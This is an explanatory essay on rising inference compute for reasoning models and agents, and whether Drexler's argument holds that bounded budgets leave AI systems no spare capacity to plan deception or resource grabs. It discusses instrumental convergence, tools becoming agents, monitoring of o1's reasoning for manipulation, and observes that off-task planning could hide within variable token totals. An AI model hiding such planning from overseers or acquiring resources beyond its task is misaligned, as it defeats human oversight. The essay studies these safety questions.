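# Growth of inference-time compute and the assumption of fixed AI budgets

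## What computing budgets are and why they matter for safety

Inference compute, also called test-time compute, is the computing a trained AI model uses to do a task, as opposed to the computing used to train it. A computing budget limits how much inference compute a system may use. Some proposals for safe AI rely on such limits because a system needs computing to plan as well as to do its work.

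The amount of computing varies enormously from one request to another. An online translator translates the sentence it is given and stops. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimates that this takes roughly 100 billion arithmetic operations per sentence, which a $150,000 machine from 2017 could perform in about a tenth of a millisecond. A coding agent, in which a model writes, runs and corrects software, can spend most of a day on one request. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark of large programming projects from the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 had to rebuild a bioinformatics program of about 16,000 lines without seeing its source code. This took 14 hours and cost $251, and the best attempts passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI thinks a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks.

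### Training, inference and tokens

Developers train a model by adjusting its internal numbers over a very large body of examples, then usually leave those numbers fixed while people use it. Training takes a large amount of computation once per model, and each later use, called inference, takes less. By Drexler's estimates, training the translator took about 10²¹ operations, as many as translating ten billion sentences. A company could therefore spend heavily on training, spread the expense over all its users, and answer each of them for very little money.

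Language models handle text as tokens, units that are often part of a word. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account of how OpenAI's coding agent works, describes how software turns the user's text into a list of integers, each of which stands for an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model produces more integers, and software turns those back into text. The output comes one token at a time. The model calculates how likely each possible next token is, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the calculation runs again for the next one. A 2,000-token reply therefore needs about twice as many runs as a 1,000-token reply, and every run occupies expensive processors.

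Providers also bill by the token. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those rates, translating a 100-token paragraph into another 100 tokens costs about half a cent. If the model first writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, which Anthropic's developer guide *Task budgets* counts as output, the same translation costs about 40 cents.

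### Reasoning models and agent loops

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate reasoning, of variable length, before it answers. OpenAI's o1 made the approach prominent in 2024. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, separate three ways of putting more computing into an answer. The model can extend a single line of reasoning. It can produce many complete answers, from which a vote or a checking program selects one. Or a search procedure can compare unfinished lines of reasoning, extend the promising ones and drop the rest. In each case the procedure carries out a series of operations *o₁, o₂, …*, each with a cost *c(oₜ)*, and has to keep within a budget *B*:

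Σ *c(oₜ)* ≤ *B*

Hariri and colleagues then treat answer quality as a function of *B*. They warn that quality may not keep rising as *B* grows, because with more candidate answers, a faulty checker has more chances to accept a wrong one.

An agent loop is a cycle in which a model uses a tool, reads the result and decides what to do next, until it stops or someone stops it. In Bolin's account, the model responds to a request with either a final message or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The surrounding software runs each command, adds the result to the record and sends the whole record back to the model. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes a run in which the agent received an empty project folder and a specification for a design tool. It worked for about 25 hours without interruption, used about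 13 million tokens and produced about 30,000 lines of code. It kept its plan and a progress log in files that it could consult later.

Because each call includes everything so far, the input adds up quickly. If a loop of 100 calls adds 1,000 tokens to the record each time, the new material comes to 100,000 tokens, but the model receives 1,000 on the first call, 2,000 on the second and so on, about 5 million in all. That input costs $40 at Fable 5.2's full price. Providers reduce this cost with caching, which stores the computation for text the model has already processed. Fable 5.2's cached input costs $0.20 per million tokens, which brings the input cost of the same loop below $2. *FlowPlan* (2026), a paper on making coding agents cheaper, points out that caching lowers the bill but not the number of tokens processed. Bolin says caching also saves computation, since the provider can reuse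 earlier work. Agents still use far more tokens than conversations do. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 software repairs and found that the agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code. Most of the agents' tokens were input.

An agent can keep working after the record of its run outgrows the model's context window, the maximum number of tokens for a single call. Developers make this possible with context compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the record with a summary. OpenAI's agent does this automatically past a set threshold, and Epoch AI built it into the agent for its benchmark.

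### Fixed, bounded and elastic budgets

People who call an AI system's resources "limited" can mean quite different things by it.

A **fixed budget** is an amount of compute that is set in advance and is the same for every instance of a task. The image classifiers of the 2010s nearly fit this definition. Drexler's figures imply that one Google design used about 1 billion operations per image, and the network carries out the same operations whether the picture shows a blank wall or a crowded street.

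A **bounded budget** is any finite limit, regardless of how much of it the system uses. For its public leaderboard, Epoch AI allows each attempt at a MirrorCode task 10 billion tokens and 7 days. A 14-hour run would use about a twelfth of that time. The benchmark's original experiments had no time limit, and one run on a large task lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

An **elastic budget** grows or shrinks with a task's difficulty, its value or the buyer's willingness to pay. *Budgets*, an Anthropic tutorial (Avilla, 2026), describes an agent that had instructions to research a market until it was confident its report was complete. Avilla capped the run at 10 cents. The platform checks spending between model calls, so the run paused at 12 cents, after 11 tool calls and before the agent had written anything. Avilla then raised the cap to $5.00, and the agent resumed and finished at $1.83.

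That run had a finite limit at every moment, but the limit rose fiftyfold once its owner wanted the result. A bounded budget can therefore still be elastic. This matters because the safety proposal depends on the word "bounded". The discussion forum LessWrong defines an AI service, in Drexler's sense, as one that delivers bounded results for a task with bounded resources in bounded time. The image classifier and Avilla's agent both meet the resource condition.

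The buyer also doesn't always decide how much is spent. Bai and colleagues had each model attempt every repair four times and found that one run could use up to 30 times as many total tokens as another on the same task. Experts' ratings of difficulty predicted the totals only weakly. Some of the increase in these budgets comes from harder work, and some comes from agents repeatedly opening and editing the same files.

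### One call, one task, one user, a whole fleet

A limit's scope also matters, and the narrowest limits cover a single call to the model. Developers who use Anthropic's models set a maximum number of output tokens per call, and the system cuts the response off at that number. This limit is strict, but an agent loop can make another call.

A limit on a whole task has to track usage across many calls. The task budgets in Anthropic's guide do this by showing the model a running countdown. In the guide's example, an agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens checks a program for security problems and uses 5,000, 6,800 and 7,200 tokens over three calls, which leaves 81,000. Text that the software resends does not count again. The countdown is advisory, and the model may overrun it to finish an action. A new message from the user, even just "Continue", starts a new turn with a fresh budget, although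 for now any earlier text still in the context counts against it. Avilla's dollar cap is firmer because the platform enforces it and includes spending by subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts. The cap covers one run and does not limit how many runs someone launches.

For a single user, the natural limit is a sum of money per day, week or month. Anthropic lets companies set such a cap for each developer, and once it is reached, the system refuses further requests until the period ends or an administrator raises the cap. In *AI makes mistakes, too*, the journalist Albergotti (2026) describes letting OpenAI's coding app buy $5 of credit whenever it ran out, with no such cap. While he was travelling, his agent got stuck reviewing the same data over and over, and he came home to a bill of almost $500.

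The top level is the fleet, meaning all the agents that a team or company runs at once. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* reported on three people who ran about 100 coding agents on an open-source project in the spring of 2026. In 30 days the agents used 603 billion tokens over 7.6 million requests. That averages about 79,000 tokens per request, which is ordinary for an agent that has to reread a long record. OpenAI, which employs project leader Peter Steinberger, paid the $1.3 million bill. The agents ran at the rate for faster service, and Steinberger said the bill would have been about $300,000 at the standard rate.

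A limit at a lower level can apply many times within one job, so the total can be much larger than the limit. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate more than a thousand subagents. If a thousand subagents each had a limit of 64,000 tokens, together they could use 64 million on what their owner regards as one job. Anyone who claims that a budget restrains an AI system therefore has to say which level the budget covers and whether the system, or a person acting on its requests, can get more.

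### From computing to planning

The safety idea is simple enough to set out in steps:

1. Planning uses computing. To work out a course of action, a system has to represent options and estimate what would follow from each. A language model does much of this in tokens.
2. If a system has only about as much computing as its task needs, any other planning takes computing away from the task. The work gets worse, or the run hits its limit.
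3. Developers want good results at low cost. They will tend to select systems that put their computing into the task, and to drop or retrain those that spend it elsewhere.
4. A system with little to spare therefore has less room for elaborate plans outside its task, including plans to deceive its overseers or to gain resources.

Drexler bases part of his safety case on this reasoning, alongside several arguments unrelated to budgets. Much of the reasoning's appeal is that it does not require anyone to interpret the system's internal workings or get its goals exactly right.

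The second step depends more on how far the budget exceeds what the task requires than on the size of the budget. The security check in Anthropic's guide needed 19,000 tokens and had 100,000, so more than four-fifths of the budget was spare. A customer who sets one ceiling for many tasks, high enough for the hardest, leaves a gap of this kind on all the easier ones. The third step assumes that wasted tokens can be recognized as waste. Token use can differ thirtyfold between two runs at the same repair even when neither does unrelated work, so a few thousand tokens of unrelated planning would be hard to find in the total.

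When Drexler wrote, translating a sentence took a ten-billionth of the computing used to train the translator, and it was reasonable to picture a future of narrow requests that each needed little computing. The following sections cover two questions. The first is whether that assumption about resources still holds for reasoning models and agents. The second is whether a finite budget still limits what an AI system can plan if someone can always raise it.

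## Drexler's 2019 proposal and its assumption about resources

Drexler wrote *Reframing Superintelligence* to challenge the picture of superintelligence as a single machine pursuing its own goals, which most earlier studies had shared. The term usually means an AI that far surpasses the cleverest humans in all intellectual work. In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that such a machine could design even better machines, which would set off an "intelligence explosion". In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom added that an agent with almost any long-term goal has reason to preserve itself, improve its intelligence and acquire resources, since these would help it achieve that goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. Drexler recalls a version of it from a conversation with the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky around 1990. In that version, even a machine whose only goal was to play the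 best possible game of chess could have a use for turning every resource within reach into chess-playing machinery.

### Services instead of a single agent

Drexler's proposal starts from how companies already build and sell AI, as systems that translate text, recognize speech or steer cars. Each system performs tasks for a client, which may be a person or another program. He expects the range of these services to widen until it covers practically everything people want done, including developing new services. He calls the result Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. The collection would be generally intelligent because it could supply any new ability on demand, but no single system would need every ability or the power to modify itself.

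Drexler applies the same model to Good's intelligence explosion. AI research consists of tasks that humans do, such as designing and testing networks. If AI can automate human tasks, it can automate these too, a few at a time, and progress could become very fast without a self-improving machine. Drexler agrees that superintelligent abilities may well arrive, but he therefore disputes the usual account of how this would happen and who would hold them.

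Much of Drexler's safety case concerns how AI systems are organized. Developers can test a component before they release it and keep it unchanged afterwards. Clients can have several systems propose plans and others criticize them, with people making the final choice. Collusion would be difficult among systems with different training, opposed roles and no memory of earlier rounds. These arguments do not depend on his arguments about computing.

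Drexler doesn't present his proposal as a complete solution. People could use AI services to build the kind of agents that worry him, and he thinks someone probably will unless others actively prevent it. He sees no clear line between a safe service and an unsafe agent. He offers the model both as a description of where AI development is heading and as advice on how to keep it safe, and he considers it fortunate that the two coincide. The distinction matters a good deal for his claims about resources, because events can prove a forecast about computing budgets wrong but not advice about them.

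### What Drexler claims about computing

Drexler extends the distinction between training and use to development as a whole, which can take far more data, computing and time than a typical service needs. A translation service, for example, does not need to include the systems that produced it.

Drexler's evidence for low running costs comes from the AI of the mid-2010s. He uses a $150,000 machine from 2017, which performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, as his reference. Baidu's Deep Speech 2 needed about a billion operations per second to transcribe speech as fast as a person talks, so one such machine, fully used, could have transcribed about a million speakers at once. It could instead have classified the images from 100,000 cameras at ten frames a second. Drexler compares each task's share of the machine with a rough estimate of the share of the brain that does similar work, and concludes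 that the machine probably has at least ten times the brain's raw capacity. Even if training for broader tasks proves expensive, he expects affordable machines, given suitable software, to do human-level work at superhuman speed.

These examples each take a roughly fixed amount of work per image, second of speech or sentence, so they provide little evidence about tasks where working longer gives a better result. Drexler expects AI services to do some of those tasks, such as proving theorems and designing spacecraft, but he gives no comparable figures for them.

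Drexler next argues that strong optimization for a bounded task acts as a constraint, whereas many writers on AI risk treated it as a source of danger. Optimization means adjusting a system until it scores as well as possible on some measure. A race car cannot carry a load of passengers because its design leaves out what racing doesn't require. Similarly, an efficient translation system will not plan a vehicle's route. Off-task abilities use resources, so an optimization process that takes resource use into account will leave them out. More broadly, he claims that optimizing a system for a task does not, in general, widen the task or increase the resources that go into it, and typically reduces them.

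Drexler then extends the argument from abilities to planning. A common fear is that a powerful system with a badly specified goal will find a perverse plan that meets the goal in an unexpected way, with terrible side effects. Planning also uses computing, so he expects cost-sensitive optimization to leave little capacity for working out such a plan. Optimized components, he writes, "will have no spare time to daydream about world domination." Acquiring resources or guarding against shutdown would be a waste for a system whose task ends when it finishes the current sentence.

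Drexler argues that competing systems must deliver results in bounded time and with bounded resources, so limits on model size, training time and running cost will tend to exclude off-task activity. He concludes that a component might perform tasks that nobody knows about, but not tasks that both use a lot of resources and are irrelevant to what its clients want. This leaves room for irrelevant activity that uses very few resources, and for resource-intensive activity that happens to help with the objective. He regards the reasoning as fundamental and applies it to systems of any level of intelligence, on any kind of hardware.

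### Bounded, but not fixed

Drexler describes the resources as "bounded", which allows the amount used to vary from one task to the next. He does not claim in any of these passages that budgets are fixed.

Drexler uses the word "fixed" to describe software. A released model can stay fixed while people use it, and a translator can act as a fixed function from one text to another. He does not make the stronger assumption that the amount of computing is fixed, though a reader could easily infer it.

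Drexler also lets developers choose the level of the budget. He writes that when they optimize a system, the weight they give to computing need not match its actual cost, and they can set that weight to shape the system. If a million tokens cost $40, a developer could train a model as though they cost $400, and the model would learn to use fewer. Economists call such an imposed value a shadow price. Some developers have since penalized token use in training, mostly to save money.

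Setting the price of computing above the market rate answers some objections to the safety argument, but it changes what holds the budget down. Companies follow a market price because they lose money if they ignore it. A higher price is a policy that someone has to adopt, and someone has to bear the loss of whatever the additional computing would have achieved.

### A toy model of the best budget

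Suppose a system works on a task with *c* tokens, and each tenfold increase in *c* raises its chance of success by the same amount, *k*:

*S(c)* = *a* + *k* log₁₀ *c*

Here *a* sets the starting level. Success is worth *B* dollars to the owner and each token costs *p*, so the expected gain is

*G(c)* = *B*(*a* + *k* log₁₀ *c*) − *pc*

One more token adds *Bk*/(*c* ln 10) to the expected value. That amount shrinks as *c* grows, while the token's cost stays at *p*. The owner does best to stop where the two are equal:

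*c\** = *Bk* / (*p* ln 10)

Multiplying both sides by *p* gives the best amount of money to spend, *Bk*/ln 10. This amount doesn't depend on the price of a token, which only affects how many tokens the owner buys.

For a task worth $100, where each tenfold increase in computing adds ten percentage points to the chance of success (*k* = 0.1), the best spend is $4.34. At $40 per million tokens, Claude Fable 5.2's output price, that buys about 109,000 tokens. If tokens become ten times cheaper, the best spend is still $4.34, and the system uses 1.09 million tokens. The table also assumes that the system succeeds 20% of the time with 1,000 tokens. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from an experiment.

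| Token price and budget | Tokens | Spend | Chance of success | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40 per million, best budget | 109,000 | $4.34 | 40% | $36.01 |
| $40 per million, a tenth of the best | 10,900 | $0.43 | 30% | $29.92 |
| $40 per million, ten times the best | 1,090,000 | $43.43 | 50% | $6.93 |
| $4 per million, best budget | 1,090,000 | $4.34 | 50% | $46.01 |

Drexler is partly right, because cost-sensitive optimization does produce a finite budget, and an owner who spends ten times too much loses most of the gain. But the best budget is much larger than the smallest one that could do the job. A rival who spends a tenth as much saves $3.91 but gives up $10 of expected value, so in this case the company that spends less is at a competitive disadvantage. The best budget also grows with the value of the task. If success is worth $10,000 instead of $100, it rises from $4.34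 to $434.

The model also gives a rough cost for Drexler's shadow price. A developer who treats tokens as twice as expensive as they are will use half as many, saving $2.17 but giving up $3.01 of expected value. The net cost is 84 cents on a $100 task, which a company that cared about safety might accept. Treating tokens as ten times as expensive as they are raises the net cost to $6.09. A developer who keeps the budget at 109,000 tokens after prices fall tenfold loses that $6.09 on every task, and loses more if prices fall again.

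All of this holds only while returns stay logarithmic. They cannot stay logarithmic indefinitely, because the chance of success cannot exceed 100%, and on many tasks they probably stop much earlier. If quality levels off at 20,000 tokens, the owner buys only 20,000 tokens, for 80 cents at the old price and 8 cents at the new one. Cheaper tokens then lower the bill without changing the amount of computing, and a rival who finds a way to do the job with 10,000 tokens wins. Drexler's expectation holds for tasks like this, which surely include translating a routine sentence. Researchers have only recently begun to use very large budgets to test which harder tasks behave the same way.

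Tokens that contribute nothing to success waste money on either kind of task, so Drexler's argument against waste also still holds. But companies have less reason to look for the waste when tokens are cheaper. Ten thousand unnecessary tokens cost 40 cents at the higher price and 4 cents at the lower one, and few companies would investigate a loss of 4 cents on a $100 task.

### Gwern on choosing how long to compute

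The essayist Gwern Branwen describes much the same trade-off in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. In this debate, a tool AI supplies information and leaves the action to people, as a map app suggests a route without driving the car. Some writers had hoped that very capable AI could stay in this role. Gwern thinks the arrangement is unstable and gives two reasons.

The economic reason is that people want results more than advice, and human involvement slows things down. If a person's review takes half the time of each decision in a trading system, even infinitely fast software can only double the system's speed. As the software improves, its owner gains more by removing the reviewer.

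Gwern's other reason is that the methods that let a system choose actions in the world also let it choose how to think. It can choose which parts of an input to examine, which examples to learn from, when to consult a database, and how long to keep computing. Gwern cites research on "adaptive computation", dating to at least 2016, in which a network spends more steps on the hard parts of a problem and fewer on the easy parts, within an overall budget. Such a network reaches a given accuracy with less computing than one that always runs the same number of steps.

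In a footnote, Gwern explains that if developers train such a network only to reduce its errors, it will use as much time as it can on every problem. Developers therefore penalize it for each step, so that it learns to stop once it has a good answer. The right penalty depends on what processors cost and how much people value the results, which correspond to *p* and *B* in the toy model.

Drexler expects pressure for efficiency to hold budgets down, but in Gwern's example the same pressure makes them vary, because using equal compute on every problem wastes it on the easy ones. A fixed budget is therefore unlikely even where everyone is trying to save compute.

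Gwern's argument gives less support to the claim that efficient systems will become dangerous. A network that decides when to stop computing is acting only in a limited sense, and taking forty steps to process a blurred photograph doesn't give it aims beyond that photograph. Drexler's AI services would include agents, provided that their tasks have limits. Gwern lists Drexler's report as a contrary view, in which narrow tools win out economically despite the benefits of agency. But the two positions are compatible on whether systems will adjust how much computing they use to suit the problem.

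The short post *Tools want to become agents* raises a further difficulty. Suppose someone asks a tool AI for the best plan to reach a goal using only the energy, money and influence that its owner has. The AI is also one of the owner's resources, possibly the most effective one, so the best plan may well use it. Limiting the computing used to draw up a plan therefore does not limit the computing needed to carry it out. Drexler would rely here on his other safeguards, such as rival proposals and human choice among them.

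### Foundation models

Drexler's report came out a month before GPT-2, the model that first drew wide attention to OpenAI's work on language models. Four years later, the report's picture of many separate systems looked dated. *AI Services (CAIS)*, LessWrong's index of writing on the proposal, lists updates by Matthew Barnett in June 2023 and Drexler in July.

Barnett read the report as describing a world in which developers train a separate model from scratch for each task, using as little computing as the task requires. He thought foundation models had overturned this picture. A foundation model is a large model that a company trains once on very broad data and then adapts to many uses at little extra cost. In his hypothetical example, if automating each task costs $1 trillion, companies will automate the economy slowly, starting with the most profitable tasks. If a general model costs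 $999 billion and each adaptation costs $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but a hundred tasks cost about $1.1 trillion instead of $100 trillion. Automation could then spread very suddenly. He also expected a few companies to dominate, because few could afford to train the best models.

Barnett's revision concerned training and mostly kept Drexler's view of running costs. General models cost more to run than specialized ones, so Barnett expected companies to compress an adapted model as much as they could while keeping its performance acceptable. A translation model could be small, but a model doing a chief executive's job might have to stay very general, whatever it cost to run. This view allows for expensive services but attributes the expense to the size of the model. Barnett did not consider that the same model might work a hundred times longer on one question than on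 another.

In the discussion that followed, one reader proposed limiting the system more strictly than Drexler had, by dividing the work into the smallest possible subtasks, giving each a short session, and erasing the system's input before starting the next. Another recalled Drexler saying that the whole ecosystem of services could fit on one floor of a single company's building, in which case Barnett's point about concentration would not be an objection.

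The longest exchange was about whether AI was heading toward unified agents. Barnett argued that GPT-4, the leading model of the time, was a bounded service of the kind Drexler had described. His opponent replied that this reflected OpenAI's business strategy more than the nature of the technology, and that the trend was toward agents. They discussed making forecasts and revisiting the question in two years. Barnett's opponent was right about the trend, since the leading companies now sell agents that can work for a day on one request.

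### Drexler's later restatements

In a July 2023 review, Drexler conceded more than Barnett had asked for. He had imagined specialized systems providing specialized services, but a single general technology could now translate, summarize, converse and write code. He had argued that one system with every ability would be harder to build than a collection of services, and he now thought language models had weakened that argument considerably, though not decisively. General agents seemed easier to build than he had supposed, and he expected people to build them. He still thought the services model fitted events well, because developers were adapting general models to particular roles through further training and instructions.

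Drexler later judged his view of resources to be partly right. Language models were under pressure to become smaller and more efficient, as he had predicted. But greater capability also raised demand, which meant more copies running, more total consumption and more effect on the world, some of it unintended. Economists call this a rebound effect, as when cheaper light leads people to burn more lamps.

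Drexler's review significantly amends his 2019 claim that optimization tends to reduce resource use. Each answer gets cheaper, but the fleet as a whole uses more resources because it produces many more answers. In the toy model, the increase occurs within a single task, because the owner buys more tokens for the same job as their price falls. The review does not discuss this second kind of increase. Drexler wrote it more than a year before reasoning models made such purchases routine.

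His later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, which sums up two years of articles on his site AI Prospects, restates the original claim more bluntly: optimization "means minimizing—not maximizing—resource consumption". The surrounding argument draws on how institutions handle large projects. Planning teams propose alternatives, decision-makers choose, and operational units carry out tasks with a defined scope and budget. AI systems could fill many of these roles, and completing an assignment on time and within budget is not an open-ended goal.

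The essay was out by January 2026, when Owen Cotton-Barratt's *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* (2026) discussed it as Drexler's latest. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy of Cotton-Barratt's piece, called the line about minimizing "flatly false", arguing that many optimization problems involve finding a maximum. One example is a salesman who wants to sell as many goods as possible.

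The line is wrong as a general statement about optimization. It is defensible if the result is held constant, since a sensible buyer choosing among systems that do the same job equally well takes the cheapest. However, buyers also choose how good a result to ask for, and the toy model shows how that choice can increase spending. The 2019 report stated the claim more carefully, tying it to bounded tasks with objectives that include costs. The essay's bluntness may come partly from how it was written. Drexler notes that Anthropic's model Claude identified and summarized the core ideas of the series, and that he then steered the revisions and edited the text.

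The institutional comparison supports the idea of a limited budget better than the claim about minimizing does. A department's budget is finite because someone with authority set it, even when the department could make good use of more. But departments also ask for increases, and those with good results often get them. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* expressly allows plans to change as results come in, so it would be odd if their budgets never changed.

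Cotton-Barratt, who has read Drexler's work for more than a decade, warns that people tend to simplify Drexler's claims and then reject the simplified versions. He reads Drexler as mapping what people could build, which comes before predicting what they will build or recommending what they should build. He also lists questions that Drexler mostly leaves to others, such as when people would want agents even if capable alternatives existed.

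On this reading, the arrival of expensive agents does little to refute the proposal, because people can still build and choose services with small budgets. The reading fits the later essays, which Drexler presents as analysis of options. It fits his 2019 claims about resources less well, because there he wrote that competitive systems *must* work within bounded resources, and he relied on competition to remove whatever their tasks did not need. If buyers get better results by paying for more computing, competition will still discourage waste, but it will also raise budgets.

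## OpenAI's o1 and o3 and the start of variable computing per answer

On September 12, 2024, OpenAI announced o1 and published evidence that the model gave better answers when it used more computing to produce them. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) included two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, a 15-question exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. One chart plotted accuracy against the computing used for reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, and the other against the computing o1 used to answer. In each chart, the points lay close to a straight line. The horizontal axes, which OpenAI left unnumbered, were logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in computing raised accuracy by about the same number of percentage points.

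The second chart has the shape that the toy model in the previous section assumes. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI series of puzzle tests, found that o1 took 70 hours to get through 400 puzzles, or ten and a half minutes each. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, took 30 minutes, or 4.5 seconds each.

On the 2024 AIME, GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%. By December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 99% on the 2025 exam, according to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. The relationship between computing and accuracy has mattered for longer than the 2024 scores, because it gave customers a reason to buy more computing for a single question.

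*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that extra computing during inference typically leaves no lasting change in the model. So o1 was still fixed in Drexler's sense, and only the amount of computing per answer varied.

### How training makes longer answers useful

Researchers had known since about 2022 that language models do better at arithmetic and logic when they write out intermediate steps, as Hariri and colleagues recount. At first they got those steps by asking for them in the prompt. With o1, OpenAI trained the model to reason at length, using reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. OpenAI published few details of its own version. The general method works like this:

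1. Developers collect problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or programming tasks with tests.
2. The model attempts each problem several times. The software picks tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ. One may go straight to an answer, while another substitutes its answer back into the equation and finds a slip.
3. A program checks the final answer and awards 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
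4. The training algorithm makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. One common version compares each attempt with the average for its group. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25.
5. The developers repeat this over a very large number of problems.

The model can learn to check its work without anyone teaching it to. If attempts that include a check succeed more often than the rest, checking receives more positive scores than negative ones and becomes more common. OpenAI reported that o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the first was failing.

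All these habits take tokens. *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2025) points to work on the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, whose developers found that written reasoning can grow much longer during this kind of training. The reward described above depends only on the answer, so a model that doubles the length of its reasoning to gain one percentage point of accuracy still earns more reward. As with the networks Gwern described, developers who want shorter reasoning have to penalize length.

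o1's additional computing takes the form of text that people can read, and OpenAI saw a safety advantage in this. It hoped to monitor the reasoning for signs that the model was, for example, manipulating a user. It concluded that it could not then train the reasoning to comply with its policies, because the text has to stay unaltered to be informative. It also decided to hide the raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons, and to show them a summary.

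### Ord's reading of the chart

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated the missing numbers on the two computing axes. Both appear to cover a hundredfold increase. More inference raised the AIME score from about 20% to about 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to about 66%. The training line is therefore about half as steep, so matching the gain from two tenfold increases in inference would take four tenfold increases in reinforcement learning, or 10,000 times as much.

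Small changes in the reading change that result a lot. A rise of 33 points over two tenfold steps is 16.5 points per step, and at that rate a gain of 60 points needs about 3.6 steps, or 4,300 times the computing. Ord also checks his estimate against a chart that OpenAI showed at the launch of o3, o1's successor. In that chart, 10,000 times more reinforcement learning raised the score on another version of the exam from about 26% to 88%, which fits well.

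Ord thinks the difference matters because of who pays and how often. He estimates that the first round of reinforcement learning added about 1% to the cost of training a model. In one example, it let the model make good use of reasoning about 30 times as long, which accounted for most of the improvement. The cost of those extra tokens, unlike the cost of training, recurs every time someone wants an answer of that quality.

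Ord also argued that reinforcement learning had improved models with little extra computing only because companies started with so little of it. Once it uses as much computing as the rest of training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total computing used for training by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had reached that point in July 2025. Ord expected companies to rely more on inference from then on.

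Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts part of this. Where a model can already solve a task by working longer, more inference often seems cheaper than more reinforcement learning. But Epoch AI doubts the figure of 10,000, which rests on a few points read off a chart without numbers. Such trends often depend on details that outsiders cannot see. Better training methods can also change the slope. In one comparison, at a much smaller scale, an improved method gained more than twice as much from each increase in computing as a common older one. OpenAI also had little reason to economize on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of the total cost. Epoch AI adds that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly, as a later section discusses.

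Ord and Epoch AI both accept that raising a score from 20% to 80% takes a hundred times more inference, which matters more for budgets than the number they dispute. Ord found the same pattern elsewhere, including in Anthropic's first reasoning model, although some combinations of model and test level off sooner or rise more slowly. Better reinforcement learning would not necessarily reduce the demand for inference. Epoch AI agrees with Ord that such training opens up new tasks largely by letting models use longer outputs productively, and harder tasks often need more steps.

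### Repeated attempts

A longer line of reasoning is only one way to spend more on a question. The model can also answer it many times. Suppose it succeeds in 10% of its attempts, each attempt is independent of the others, and a perfect checker recognizes a right answer when one appears. All *n* attempts fail with probability 0.9ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

With 22 attempts, this comes to 1 − 0.098, or about 90%. If each attempt uses 5,000 tokens at $40 per million, it costs 20 cents, and all 22 cost $4.40. Another 22 attempts cost another $4.40 and raise the chance from 90% to 99%. For a harder problem that the model solves once in a hundred attempts, reaching 90% takes 230 attempts and costs $46.

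Some tasks have perfect checkers; a computer can verify a formal proof, for instance. On other tasks, the checker's mistakes limit accuracy. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of being right, the checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones, and the system returns the first answer accepted. Each attempt then has a 10% chance of yielding an accepted right answer and a 4.5% chance of yielding an accepted wrong one. The returned answer is therefore right 10 times out of 14.5, or 69% of the time, and allowing more attempts doesn't improve that.

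When there is no checker, the system can return the most common answer among its attempts. This works well if the model's mistakes are spread across many different answers. But if the right answer turns up in 10% of attempts and one wrong answer in 15%, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to be returned.

In OpenAI's tests, taking a vote among 64 samples helped o1 much more on the 2024 AIME, a math exam, than on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The vote raised o1's AIME score from 74% to 83%, and with 1,000 samples and a second model trained to score them, o1 reached 93%. On GPQA, the 64-sample vote raised the score only from 77.3% to 78.0%, and the score on the biology questions fell slightly.

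The vote and the scoring model each added five or six percentage points per tenfold increase in computing, compared with about 30 in Ord's reading of the o1 chart. Part of the gap is because both methods started at 74%, which left less to gain. In the toy model, an owner with a $100 task should spend about $13 if each tenfold increase adds 30 points, and about $2 if it adds five.

Choosing well among many attempts can substantially improve a model's results. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the same rules as the human contestants, with 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote many programs for each problem and used tests and a scoring model to choose which 50 to submit. It scored 213 points, around the middle of the field. Choosing at random would have scored 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem,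 it scored 362, enough for a gold medal, without a selection method, because the contest's judging checked the programs.

### Search and budget forcing

Repeated sampling wastes tokens on attempts that go wrong early and continue to the end. A search procedure is meant to avoid this by dropping weak lines of reasoning before they finish. In a sudoku, a program can safely abandon any partial solution with two sevens in one row, because no later move will repair it. Most reasoning has no such certain test, so the procedure relies on a trained model's estimate of which lines are promising. Hariri and colleagues point out that if the search drops every line that leads to the right answer, additional computing cannot recover that answer.

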